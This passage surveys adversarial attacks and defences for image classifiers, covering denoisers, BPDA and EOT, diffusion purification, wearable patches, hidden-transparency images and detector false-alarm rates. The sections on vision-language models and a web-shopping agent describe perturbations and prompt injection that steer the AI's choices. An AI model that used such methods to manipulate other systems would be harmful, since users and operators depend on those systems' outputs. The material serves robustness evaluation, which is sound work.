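A denoiser doesn't flag adversarial images, so an attacker who knows about it only has to find a perturbation that still fools the classifier after denoising. If g is the denoiser and f is the classifier, the system computes f(g(x)). This function maps pixel values to a label, so it is itself an image classifier and can have its own adversarial perturbations.

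Suppose a classifier computes the score 3a − b from two neighbouring pixels a and b, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8. The perturbation that raises the score most is (+8, −8), which adds 32. A filter that replaces both pixels with their average removes this perturbation. But with the filter in place the score is a + b, so an attacker who knows about the filter can add 16 by using (+8, +8). The filter halves the largest possible increase, but someone who tested it only against the original perturbation would conclude that it prevents any increase.

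### Attacking through the denoiser

To find the new perturbation, the attacker runs PGD on f(g(x)) instead of f(x). An ordinary attack may fail even though damaging perturbations exist, because some denoisers contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, and some make random choices that change the gradient on every run. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, after *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

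Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the missing gradient. The attacker runs the real denoiser to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had produced that output. The simplest choice is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

Treating the denoiser as the identity function when computing gradients is reasonable when its output stays close to its input. JPEG compression with a rounding step of 24 rounds coefficients of 10 and 11 to 0, so the true gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. If a larger coefficient would raise the classifier's loss, an attacker using the identity approximation keeps increasing it. Once the coefficient passes 12, it rounds to 24 and the change reaches the classifier.

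Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence K times with different random numbers ω and maximises the average loss:

(1/K) · Σ L(f(g(x + δ; ω_k)), y)

Suppose that for one pixel value the gradient is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. A single run gives the wrong sign 40% of the time, the average of 25 runs about 15%, and the average of 100 runs only about 2%. EOT therefore takes the attacker more computing time, which matters for slow denoisers such as diffusion models.

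Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used these tools on defences that transform the input. According to Kherchouche and colleagues, BPDA broke most such defences, and randomised ones withstood black-box and grey-box attackers but failed against white-box ones. Shin and Song used a different method against JPEG. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that they bypassed the defence entirely by writing a version of JPEG that has a gradient.

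### Pixel Deflection and the guided denoiser

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested two defences that a leading computer vision conference had just accepted. Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, then smooths the noisy result. The high-level representation guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans the image before classification. Both tests used ImageNet photographs, the defence designers' code and a perturbation budget of 4, smaller than the budgets in the original papers.

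With BPDA in place of the pixel replacement, the attack reduced Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label for 97% of images. Because the defence is random, Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the image received that label in nine runs out of ten.

Because the guided denoiser has a gradient and uses no randomness, Athalye and Carlini could attack it with ordinary PGD, run through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time. The defence had looked strong only because its designers tested it with attacks that ignored the denoiser. They called these tests "white-box", but acknowledged that the attacks were what Carlini and Wagner call oblivious, meaning unaware of the defence.

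Athalye and Carlini argue that withstanding attackers who are unaware of the defence is of little interest. Carlini and Wagner had defined this category as an extremely weak attacker to show that some defences failed even then. Athalye and Carlini add that many published defences already withstand such attackers, and that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence.

### The white-box test of BM3D

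Kherchouche and colleagues attacked their own system, which sends images flagged by a scene-statistics detector to the BM3D filter. They used BPDA, replacing the filter with the identity function when computing the gradient, and ran PGD with several step counts. They compared their system with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and with ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. Their system was the most accurate on all three datasets, except in the seven-step test on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, where ME-Net led by about three percentage points.

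An attacker can try to fool the system with a perturbation that survives BM3D, or with one that the detector passes as clean, so that the image reaches the classifier unfiltered. Kherchouche and colleagues describe an approximation for the denoiser only, and their attack has no term for the detector's score. Their test therefore doesn't cover the second approach, even though ordinary PGD easily fools the classifier when images are unfiltered.

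Even the first route may have been easier than the test suggests. The network that sets BM3D's threshold was trained partly on examples with a threshold of zero, at which the filter's first pass removes nothing. An attacker could try to push the predicted threshold towards zero, but the identity approximation leaves this network out of the gradient, so the search has no direct way to find such a perturbation.

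### Compression and realism

Räber and colleagues tested newer compression methods, in which neural networks encode an image and then rebuild it. They distinguish two goals for the rebuilt image. Low distortion means it is close to the original, pixel by pixel or by a similar measure. High realism means it looks like a natural photograph, whether or not it matches the original. If a compressor discards the texture of a tree's leaves, the rebuilt image may show a blur or plausible new leaves, and only the new leaves are realistic.

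They used several adaptive attacks. One ran PGD directly through the compressor, and two used BPDA, one with the identity function and one with a network trained to imitate the compressor. Another maximised the compressor's distortion. For compressors with an adjustable level of realism, they also computed the gradient at a different setting from the one the defence used. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack on each compressor. For MRIC, they used only PGD.

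| Compressor | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC (high-realism counterpart) | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

Realism helped in every comparison, and at a budget of 4 it more than doubled CRDR's accuracy. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction gives some inherent robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They suggest that the invented details hide the perturbation and keep the image within the range of images the classifier was trained on.

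The figures are still low, and the attacks normally ran for only ten steps. Extra steps made PGD more damaging in Mądry and colleagues' tests, so a longer search might well lower these figures further. It is also hard to tell whether a compressor reduces the number of damaging perturbations or makes them harder to find. If a small change to the input causes the compressor to invent different leaves, the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby, and PGD will have difficulty finding a damaging perturbation even when one exists.

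### What diffusion purification owes to randomness

The same difficulty is greater for diffusion purifiers, which add fresh random noise to every image. The reported robustness of DiffPure has fallen as attacks have improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists the reported accuracies for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.6% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 46.8% and 45.8% in two later evaluations that used PGD with EOT, and 16.8% in another that removed the effect of randomness.

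Liu and Wei measured the effect of randomness by letting the attacker use the same random numbers as the defence. They used PGD through the whole purifier on CIFAR-10 and BPDA on ImageNet.

| Condition | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNet, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack, new random numbers each time | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| The same attack with EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attack using the defence's random numbers | 23.7% | 29.5% |

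Most of the apparent robustness disappears in the last row because the purifier's output depends far more on its own noise than on the attacker's change. Liu and Wei found that, in the region around an image that an attacker could reach, the internal randomness had about 170 times as large an effect as varying the input. Perturbations computed with two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08, so an attack on one run is of little use for predicting the next.

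EOT only partly solves this, because it finds a perturbation that works against the average of many runs, while the defence classifies the image with a single run. Liu and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, in which a perturbation computed on one system is used on another. The perturbations it produced had a correlation of 0.17 with those computed for the actual run, which is better than 0.08 but still weak.

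Whether the last row is the fair test depends on what the attacker can know. A service that draws new, unpredictable random numbers for every image keeps them from the attacker, much as a secret key would. But randomness also means that an attacker who retries the same image gets a new chance each time. If a perturbed image fools the classifier on 30% of runs and the service allows five attempts, at least one will succeed 83% of the time. A deployment that reuses its random numbers, or generates them predictably, is closer to the last row even on the first attempt.

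The 23.7% that remains is real protection against this attack, and Liu and Wei trace it to compression of a different kind. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier brings slightly different images closer together. They measure this with a compression rate:

‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here η is a small random change. A rate of 0.25 means the purifier shrinks the change to a quarter of its size. On CIFAR-10, 10 noising steps gave a rate of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.1% with the random numbers fixed. At 50 steps the rate was 0.30 and the accuracy 8.6%, and at 150 steps they were 0.20 and 35.3%. The filter in the two-pixel example works in the same way, reducing the largest possible effect on the score from 32 to 16.

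### Purified images and their originals

A purifier can shrink the differences between images without recovering the original. Liu and Wei perturbed CIFAR-10 images with PGD and measured their distance from the clean versions before and after purification. The error left after purification was usually less harmful than the attack's, but larger. The L2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, which means the typical change per pixel value rose from about 5 to about 17 on a scale of 0 to 255. A standard index of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

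Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They added random patterns of ±16 to an image, purified each version several times, and recorded how every pixel value in the output responded. At some locations the output barely changed, which they count as fully purified. At many more, it shifted in the same direction whichever way the input had moved. They infer that purification usually smooths or redirects a perturbation and rarely restores the response to the clean image. Because they used random noise, their evidence about optimised perturbations is indirect.

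Their maps also help explain why BPDA works better against some denoisers than others. Mean filters and JPEG leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers visibly alter even clean images, so the identity function approximates their gradient poorly. This casts doubt on the ImageNet column in Liu and Wei's results, because a better attack than BPDA might have done more damage.

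Wang and colleagues built one by using a simplified diffusion purifier as the approximation. It takes only three denoising steps, so its gradient needs little computation. They ran 40 steps of PGD through it, averaging over five random runs at each step, and then applied the resulting perturbations unchanged to eight other purifiers. The perturbation budget was 4, and all the systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the share of images that each system mislabelled.

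| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | Attack through the simplified purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4%, which includes the undefended classifier. Without it, the average is 79.5%. Some of these successes are ordinary errors, as the first column shows, but such errors account for only a small share of the successes against the diffusion purifiers. DiffPure kept only 36.4% of its labels against an attacker who never ran it and did not know its random numbers. Randomness therefore gives much less protection than the correlation of 0.08 might suggest, at least when the attacker has a good approximation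 and the same classifier.

### Purifiers in front of a web-browsing agent

Not all the recent evidence goes against purification. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested it on an AI agent that reads a picture of a web shop and chooses one of five products. The attacker perturbed the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation budget was 64, large enough to see, but people could still recognise the products.

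The defence-unaware attacker had eight perturbations per page, some low-frequency and others designed to survive resizing, blur, noise and compression. Lin and colleagues scored each defence on the most damaging one. The adaptive attacker started from such a perturbation and ran 60 more steps through the defence, using BPDA for JPEG and averaging over two random draws for the noisy defences. The table gives the share of pages on which the agent still chose correctly. The first five rows cover 60 pages and the last two only 20.

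| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their effectiveness, and the agent scored below the 20% it would get by choosing at random. Three of the diffusion purifiers did far better. With Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the regions the model attends to, the agent was correct on more than half the pages. With the version that has more noise in the other regions, it was correct on 80.8%. That version lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the standard version.

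Lin and colleagues are right to call the adaptive results for diffusion purifiers upper bounds. Two draws per step is very few for a defence that depends heavily on randomness. In the earlier example of a gradient with the right sign in 60% of runs, two draws would both have the right sign only 36% of the time. For such tests, Lin and colleagues specify running the attack for longer and checking that accuracy does not rise with the perturbation budget. If a larger budget makes the attack less successful, the search is failing, because the attacker could always have used the smaller perturbation.

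SSNI and DiffCAP both use the image to decide how much noise to add, which is also a weakness. SSNI's estimated noise level was only about 1% higher on pages with a low-frequency perturbation than on clean pages, because the perturbation resembled ordinary content. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages as much as SSNI did was 18.3 points more accurate against the defence-unaware attacks.

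An attacker can also prepare for compression without knowing its exact setting. In another test, the agent answered questions about text in photographs. The attack budget was 8, and the defence was JPEG compression at quality 20. Attacks designed to survive qualities from 60 to 95 left the agent with 70.6% accuracy. Adding an attack that covered qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 58.5%.

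### A defence that blocks the gradient

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report much higher white-box accuracy in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*. Their defence first blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, a step they call adversarial anti-aliasing. For ImageNet, it replaces each pixel with the mean of the 14 other pixels in a block three high and five wide. A diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution images then restores the detail. Under PGD with EOT, they report 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, and 66.9% on ImageNet at a budget of 4, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure.

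For the new figures, Dai and colleagues computed the attack's gradient through the diffusion model only. They explain that the blurring code uses in-place operations, which overwrite values in memory and cut off the gradient. The attacker therefore optimised against a system without the blur.

Averaging does not inherently block the gradient. Its gradient is simple because each of the 14 neighbours contributes exactly 1/14 to the result. An attacker could rewrite the step in a few lines of code that preserve the gradient, and use BPDA for the conversion to whole-number pixel values that follows. The blocked gradient makes damaging perturbations harder to find with the original code, but it does not eliminate any of them.

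With the two-pixel filter, an attacker who ignores the averaging chooses (+8, −8), which the filter cancels, and never tries (+8, +8), which gets through. Similarly, an attack computed without the blur may use much of its perturbation budget on fine patterns that the blur erases. A broad patch of raised brightness passes through almost unchanged, but a gradient computed without the blur does not favour it.

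Dai and colleagues also tested their defence against BPDA and measured 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence for the defence, because Wang and colleagues found BPDA's identity approximation unsuited to diffusion purifiers. Dai and colleagues also found that converting AutoAttack images to ordinary whole-number pixel values was enough alone to restore 38% of the correct labels, which suggests that the starting perturbations were fragile. They accept that an adaptive attacker can overcome this conversion. A convincing test of their defence would differentiate through the average, approximate the diffusion model with a simplified version, and use many random draws. Their defence may be better than earlier ones, but the comparison with DiffPure cannot show this while the attack leaves out a step.

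### Perturbations designed to survive a denoiser

Some people add perturbations to their own images to protect them, for example from software that alters their faces or copies their artistic style. Here the adversary is the person using the denoiser, who acts after the protection has been applied. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, gave protected images to ordinary image-editing models with an instruction such as "Denoise the image". This defeated a wide range of protection schemes.

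Pleimling and colleagues then tried to design perturbations that would survive denoising. They worked with UnGANable, which protects a face photograph by preventing a generative model from reconstructing it accurately. They added one of their denoisers, SDXL, to the procedure that computes the perturbation, denoising the image after every step so that the next step would account for the denoiser's effect. They tested this on 17 photographs whose protection the denoiser had already removed. With the new perturbations, the share of reconstructed faces that matched the original person fell from 100% to 83%, so the protection survived on about three photographs.

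With so few images, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 40%. The choice of photographs also matters, because the original protection had failed on all 17. A second scheme, SIREN, marks images so that their owner can tell whether someone has trained a model on them. Even when the marks were designed to account for the denoiser, cleaning reduced the detection rate from 0.99 to 0.00.

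These failures leave open whether some perturbation could survive. In the UnGANable experiment, the quantity the search was meant to increase stopped improving after four steps, which suggests that the search failed, as it did in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector. Pleimling and colleagues recommend putting protective perturbations into low frequencies, and found this promising in the watermarking scheme VINE. But cropping 0.7% of the image destroyed VINE's watermark.

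## Defences against attackers with limited knowledge or means

Many of the defences that adaptive attackers broke had worked well against attackers who did not know about them. Whether such a defence is worth deploying depends on who will attack it, and researchers disagree about which attacker to assume.

Those who assume an adaptive attacker argue that a defence is hard to keep secret, especially once its designers have published a paper and code. An attacker also has to work out an evasion only once, and can then reuse it on any number of images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence must withstand future as well as existing attacks. They circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference.

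The opposing case comes mainly from network intrusion detection, where software looks for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see the gradients of a deployed model, and that intrusion detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade such a system. The slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients" came from Apruzzese's work with industry, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

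This argument applies only partly to images. Traffic features constrain one another, whereas anyone who uploads an image file can set every pixel value independently. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake by the classifier.

An attacker can search for a perturbation without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the system's final decision. It starts with a large perturbation that fools the model, then shrinks it while checking that the model is still wrong. If that decision comes from the classifier and its defence together, the search adapts to the defence without the attacker knowing what it is. Limiting an attacker's knowledge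 therefore protects a system mainly when it also denies them feedback.

### Printed patches and clothing

Someone trying to hide from a surveillance camera cannot edit its pixels, but can hold up a printed patch or wear patterned clothes. The same pattern has to work across many poses, distances and backgrounds, which tends to require strong contrast. Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), presented by Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, uses that contrast to find the pattern and protect models that detect people in images.

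ASD converts the image to greyscale and applies a wavelet transform, which measures frequency content separately in each part of the image. For a two-by-two block with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it computes three differences:

h = ½(b + d − a − c), v = ½(c + d − a − b), g = ½(a + d − b − c)

The block's strength is √(h² + v² + g²). Vertical stripes of 0.3 and 0.7, on a scale of 0 to 1, have a strength of 0.4, while an even patch of sky has a strength of 0. To measure coarser patterns, ASD replaces each block with half the sum of its values and repeats the calculation, up to three levels in all. It averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and blurs every region where the average exceeds 0.17 at the first level, 0.34 at the second or 0.68 at the third. The person-finding model then runs on the original image and on versions blurred using one, two and three levels, and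 ASD merges the results.

Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks. The "direct" attack follows the gradient through the blur and the model, the "loss" attack adds a penalty for large wavelet coefficients, and the "range" attack keeps pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585, where no pattern can exceed any of the thresholds. Against a patch called AdvPatch, ASD with an ordinary model had an average precision of 71.7% under the direct attack, 71.9% under the loss attack and 58.8% under the range attack. The direct attack probably did less damage than the range attack because the threshold has no usable gradient to direct the search towards patterns that stay below it.

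ASD works much better with an adversarially trained model. The table gives average precision under adaptive attack for Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. AdvPatch and AdvTshirt are patches, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover whole garments, AdvCaT in camouflage colours.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ASD | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
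| Adversarial training | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that patterns need more contrast to fool an adversarially trained model, which makes them easier for ASD to find. Combining ASD with adversarial training averaged 68.7%, about 22 points above the best earlier defence paired with the same training. For another model, YOLOv8, they claim a lead of 10.2 points, but that lead is over adversarial training alone. LGS, an older method, averaged 53.1% in the same table, only 4.7 points below ASD.

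In their theoretical argument for combining the two defences, they prove that a small change to the pixels produces small wavelet coefficients, then wrongly infer that small coefficients imply a small change. A plain grey patch on a black shirt changes the pixels greatly, but its coefficients are zero except at its border. An attacker could also use colour to evade ASD, which measures only brightness. Stripes of red (255, 0, 0) and green (0, 130, 0) both have a luminance of about 76, so they almost disappear in greyscale. The range attack excludes such colours, and testing them would show whether adversarial training defends against them.

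The physical test used video frames of people wearing adversarial clothes made to fool an undefended model. ASD with adversarial training scored 100% on both types of clothing, but adversarial training alone scored 99% on one and 100% on the other. The test therefore supports adversarial training against an attacker who doesn't know the defence, but gives little evidence of what ASD adds.

### Images with hidden transparency

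Some image files store a fourth value for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque it is. Software that displays the image blends the stored colour with the background, but many vision systems discard alpha and read only the stored colour. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, used this difference to show people a metal screw while a model read a cat. On a white background with a brightness of 1, the required alpha is:

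α = (1 − displayed brightness) / (1 − stored brightness)

If the hidden cat has a brightness of 0.2 at some pixel and the visible screw has 0.8, α is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The displayed value on a white background is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The attacker needs no information about the model, but the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. This is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, because the model correctly labels the picture it receives.

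The detector of Jiang and colleagues reconstructs both views in greyscale and adds two measures of disagreement:

score = (1 − histogram overlap) + mean squared difference

The overlap is 1 when both views have the same brightness distribution. For the screw, the overlap was 0.011 and the mean squared difference was 0.125, giving a score of 1.11, above the threshold of 0.406. On 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the detector missed 4.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean images, with an AUC of 0.998. Jiang and colleagues also claim to have detected every attack with no false alarms in a test of "multiple" images, but the larger test is better evidence.

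They rate their detector's resistance to adaptive attack as moderate to strong but describe no such attack. An attacker could confine the hidden picture to 30% of the image. The other 70% would be identical in both views, so the overlap would be at least 0.7. If brightness differed by 0.5 within the altered area, the mean squared difference would be 0.075 and the score at most 0.375, which is below the threshold.

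A service can avoid the problem without a detector by blending every image with a fixed background before classifying it. The model then receives what a person would see on that background, so the two can see different images only if the person views the image on a different background.

### Transferred attacks on vision-language models

In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) tested image-cleaning defences against attackers who cannot query the target model or see its gradients. They used their platform, RedPhys, to ask vision-language models about driving, robot manipulation and other physical scenes. The attacker prepares each case once, using substitute models or other outside tools. Sceptics of adaptive testing consider a similarly limited attacker realistic.

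PAD finds and removes patches, while FreqPure uses a diffusion model and filters the image's frequencies. BlueSuffix denoises the image, rewrites the user's text and adds a protective instruction. The table gives the average share of wrong answers from nine models.

| Attack | No defence | PAD | FreqPure | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 48.1% | 47.8% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 47.0% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 45.6% |
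| AnyAttack | 50.0% | 49.8% | 47.6% | 48.8% |
| FigStep | 49.1% | 48.9% | 48.7% | 50.8% |
| PromptInject | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 43.9% |

FOA-Attack and AnyAttack perturb the pixels with a budget of 16, and AdvDiffVLM generates an altered image with a diffusion model. FigStep adds a second image containing misleading text, and PromptInject changes only the written question, so cleaning the pixels was unlikely to stop either. PAD was also unlikely to stop any of the five attacks, because none of them uses a patch.

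Even without an attack, the 13 models in the study have an average error rate of 32.9%, so a defence should be judged by how many of the additional errors it prevents. For the five models with separate results, FreqPure prevented between about a quarter and a half of the errors added by FOA-Attack, but far fewer of those added by AdvDiffVLM. These attackers had not prepared for any of the defences, so an attacker's limited knowledge is not enough to make image cleaning effective.

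One reason may be that FOA-Attack optimises its perturbation over random crops of the image, which favours perturbations that survive processing. Even so, in a separate test of one model, slight rotation, rescaling and brightness changes reduced errors under FOA-Attack from 49.5% to 42.2%. This reduction is at least as large as FreqPure's average improvement. Under another attack, Chain-of-Attack, the same transformations increased errors from 55.2% to 58.2%.

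Restricting where an attacker could make changes had a much larger effect. PhysPatch, which perturbs only selected regions, produced an error rate of 33.0% with no defence, almost the same as without an attack. But its budget was also 16, whereas a printed patch can use any colour, so this result does not show that printed patches are harmless.

### Secret statistics and random choices

A defender can also deliberately limit what the attacker knows. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) used a secret random subset of a larger feature set to detect images altered by median filtering or a form of contrast adjustment. The attacker did not know the subset, so attacked a detector that used every feature. Chen and colleagues prove that the secret random selection makes the detector significantly more secure, with a negligible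 loss of performance when there is no attack.

Suppose a detector measures four features, each equal to 3 for a manipulated image, and flags the image if their average exceeds 1.5. An attacker who can easily change the first two features reduces them to 0, which lowers the average to 1.5 and avoids detection. If the detector secretly uses only the last two, their average is still 3 and the image is flagged. But an attacker who expects a secret choice can reduce all four features to 1.5 and avoid detection whichever ones are used. Secrecy then makes the attack harder only as far as the last two features are difficult to change.

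*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) applies the same idea to features from a neural network. The detector uses only some of the features, selected by a secret key that stays the same in training and operation. The paper calls an attacker who knows everything except the key "semi white-box". Such an attacker could train several detectors with different keys and look for a perturbation that evades them on average, much as attackers use EOT against a randomised denoiser.

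An attacker can also use queries to learn what a fixed key hides, by starting with an image that only just passes, changing one statistic at a time and seeing which changes trigger the alarm. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes work that copied the decisions of commercial classifiers using perhaps ten thousand or more queries. It adds that copying large networks may take orders of magnitude more, and that the random queries used in that work are easy to detect. Later attacks use more realistic queries. A service can slow such attacks by limiting queries and not telling users when an image raises an alarm.

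Changing the key makes an attacker's old information less useful, but in these designs it also requires retraining the detector. Making fresh random choices for each image avoids retraining, although an attacker who can retry gets another chance each time. Neither approach reliably stops transfer attacks, which require no queries. Perturbations computed on a simplified diffusion purifier worked against several others, and RedPhys attackers raised error rates on commercial models they could not inspect.

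### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that works against its expected attackers can still be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 99 attacks and 9,999 clean images, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. At 30 seconds per alarm, a person would need about 84 hours to check them all.

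At the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real, and about 0.001% for 90% to be real. The table applies published error rates to the same million images. Yue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*, add random noise to an image and measure how much the classifier's output probabilities change.

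| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, enhanced Rich Model, FGSM at budget 8 | 99.4% | 0.7% | 6,999 | 1.4% |
| Kherchouche and colleagues, PGD on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.0% | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, hidden transparency | 95.4% | 3.2% | 31,997 | 0.3% |
| Yue and colleagues, PGD on CIFAR-10 | 95% | 7.75% | 77,492 | 0.1% |

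Even the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Aldahdooh and colleagues measured for scene statistics on house numbers would have to be about 50 times lower for half the alarms to be real. Other common scores can make this problem hard to see. The detector of Yue and colleagues has an AUC of 97.75% in the test shown, and FeatureLens's high accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was measured on test sets in which half the images were adversarial.

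Many test sets are also too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for deployment. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm, three times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the service does with flagged images. If it only sends them to a slower classifier, a rate of 1% means that this classifier processes about 1% of all images received. If it rejects them, the same rate means turning away 9,999 legitimate images.

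Counting alarms by account helps against attackers who need many queries. At a false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 images triggers about 10 alarms, while an attacker who sends the same number and has half of them flagged triggers about 500. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts is harder to identify this way, and one who submits a single transferred image triggers at most one alarm.
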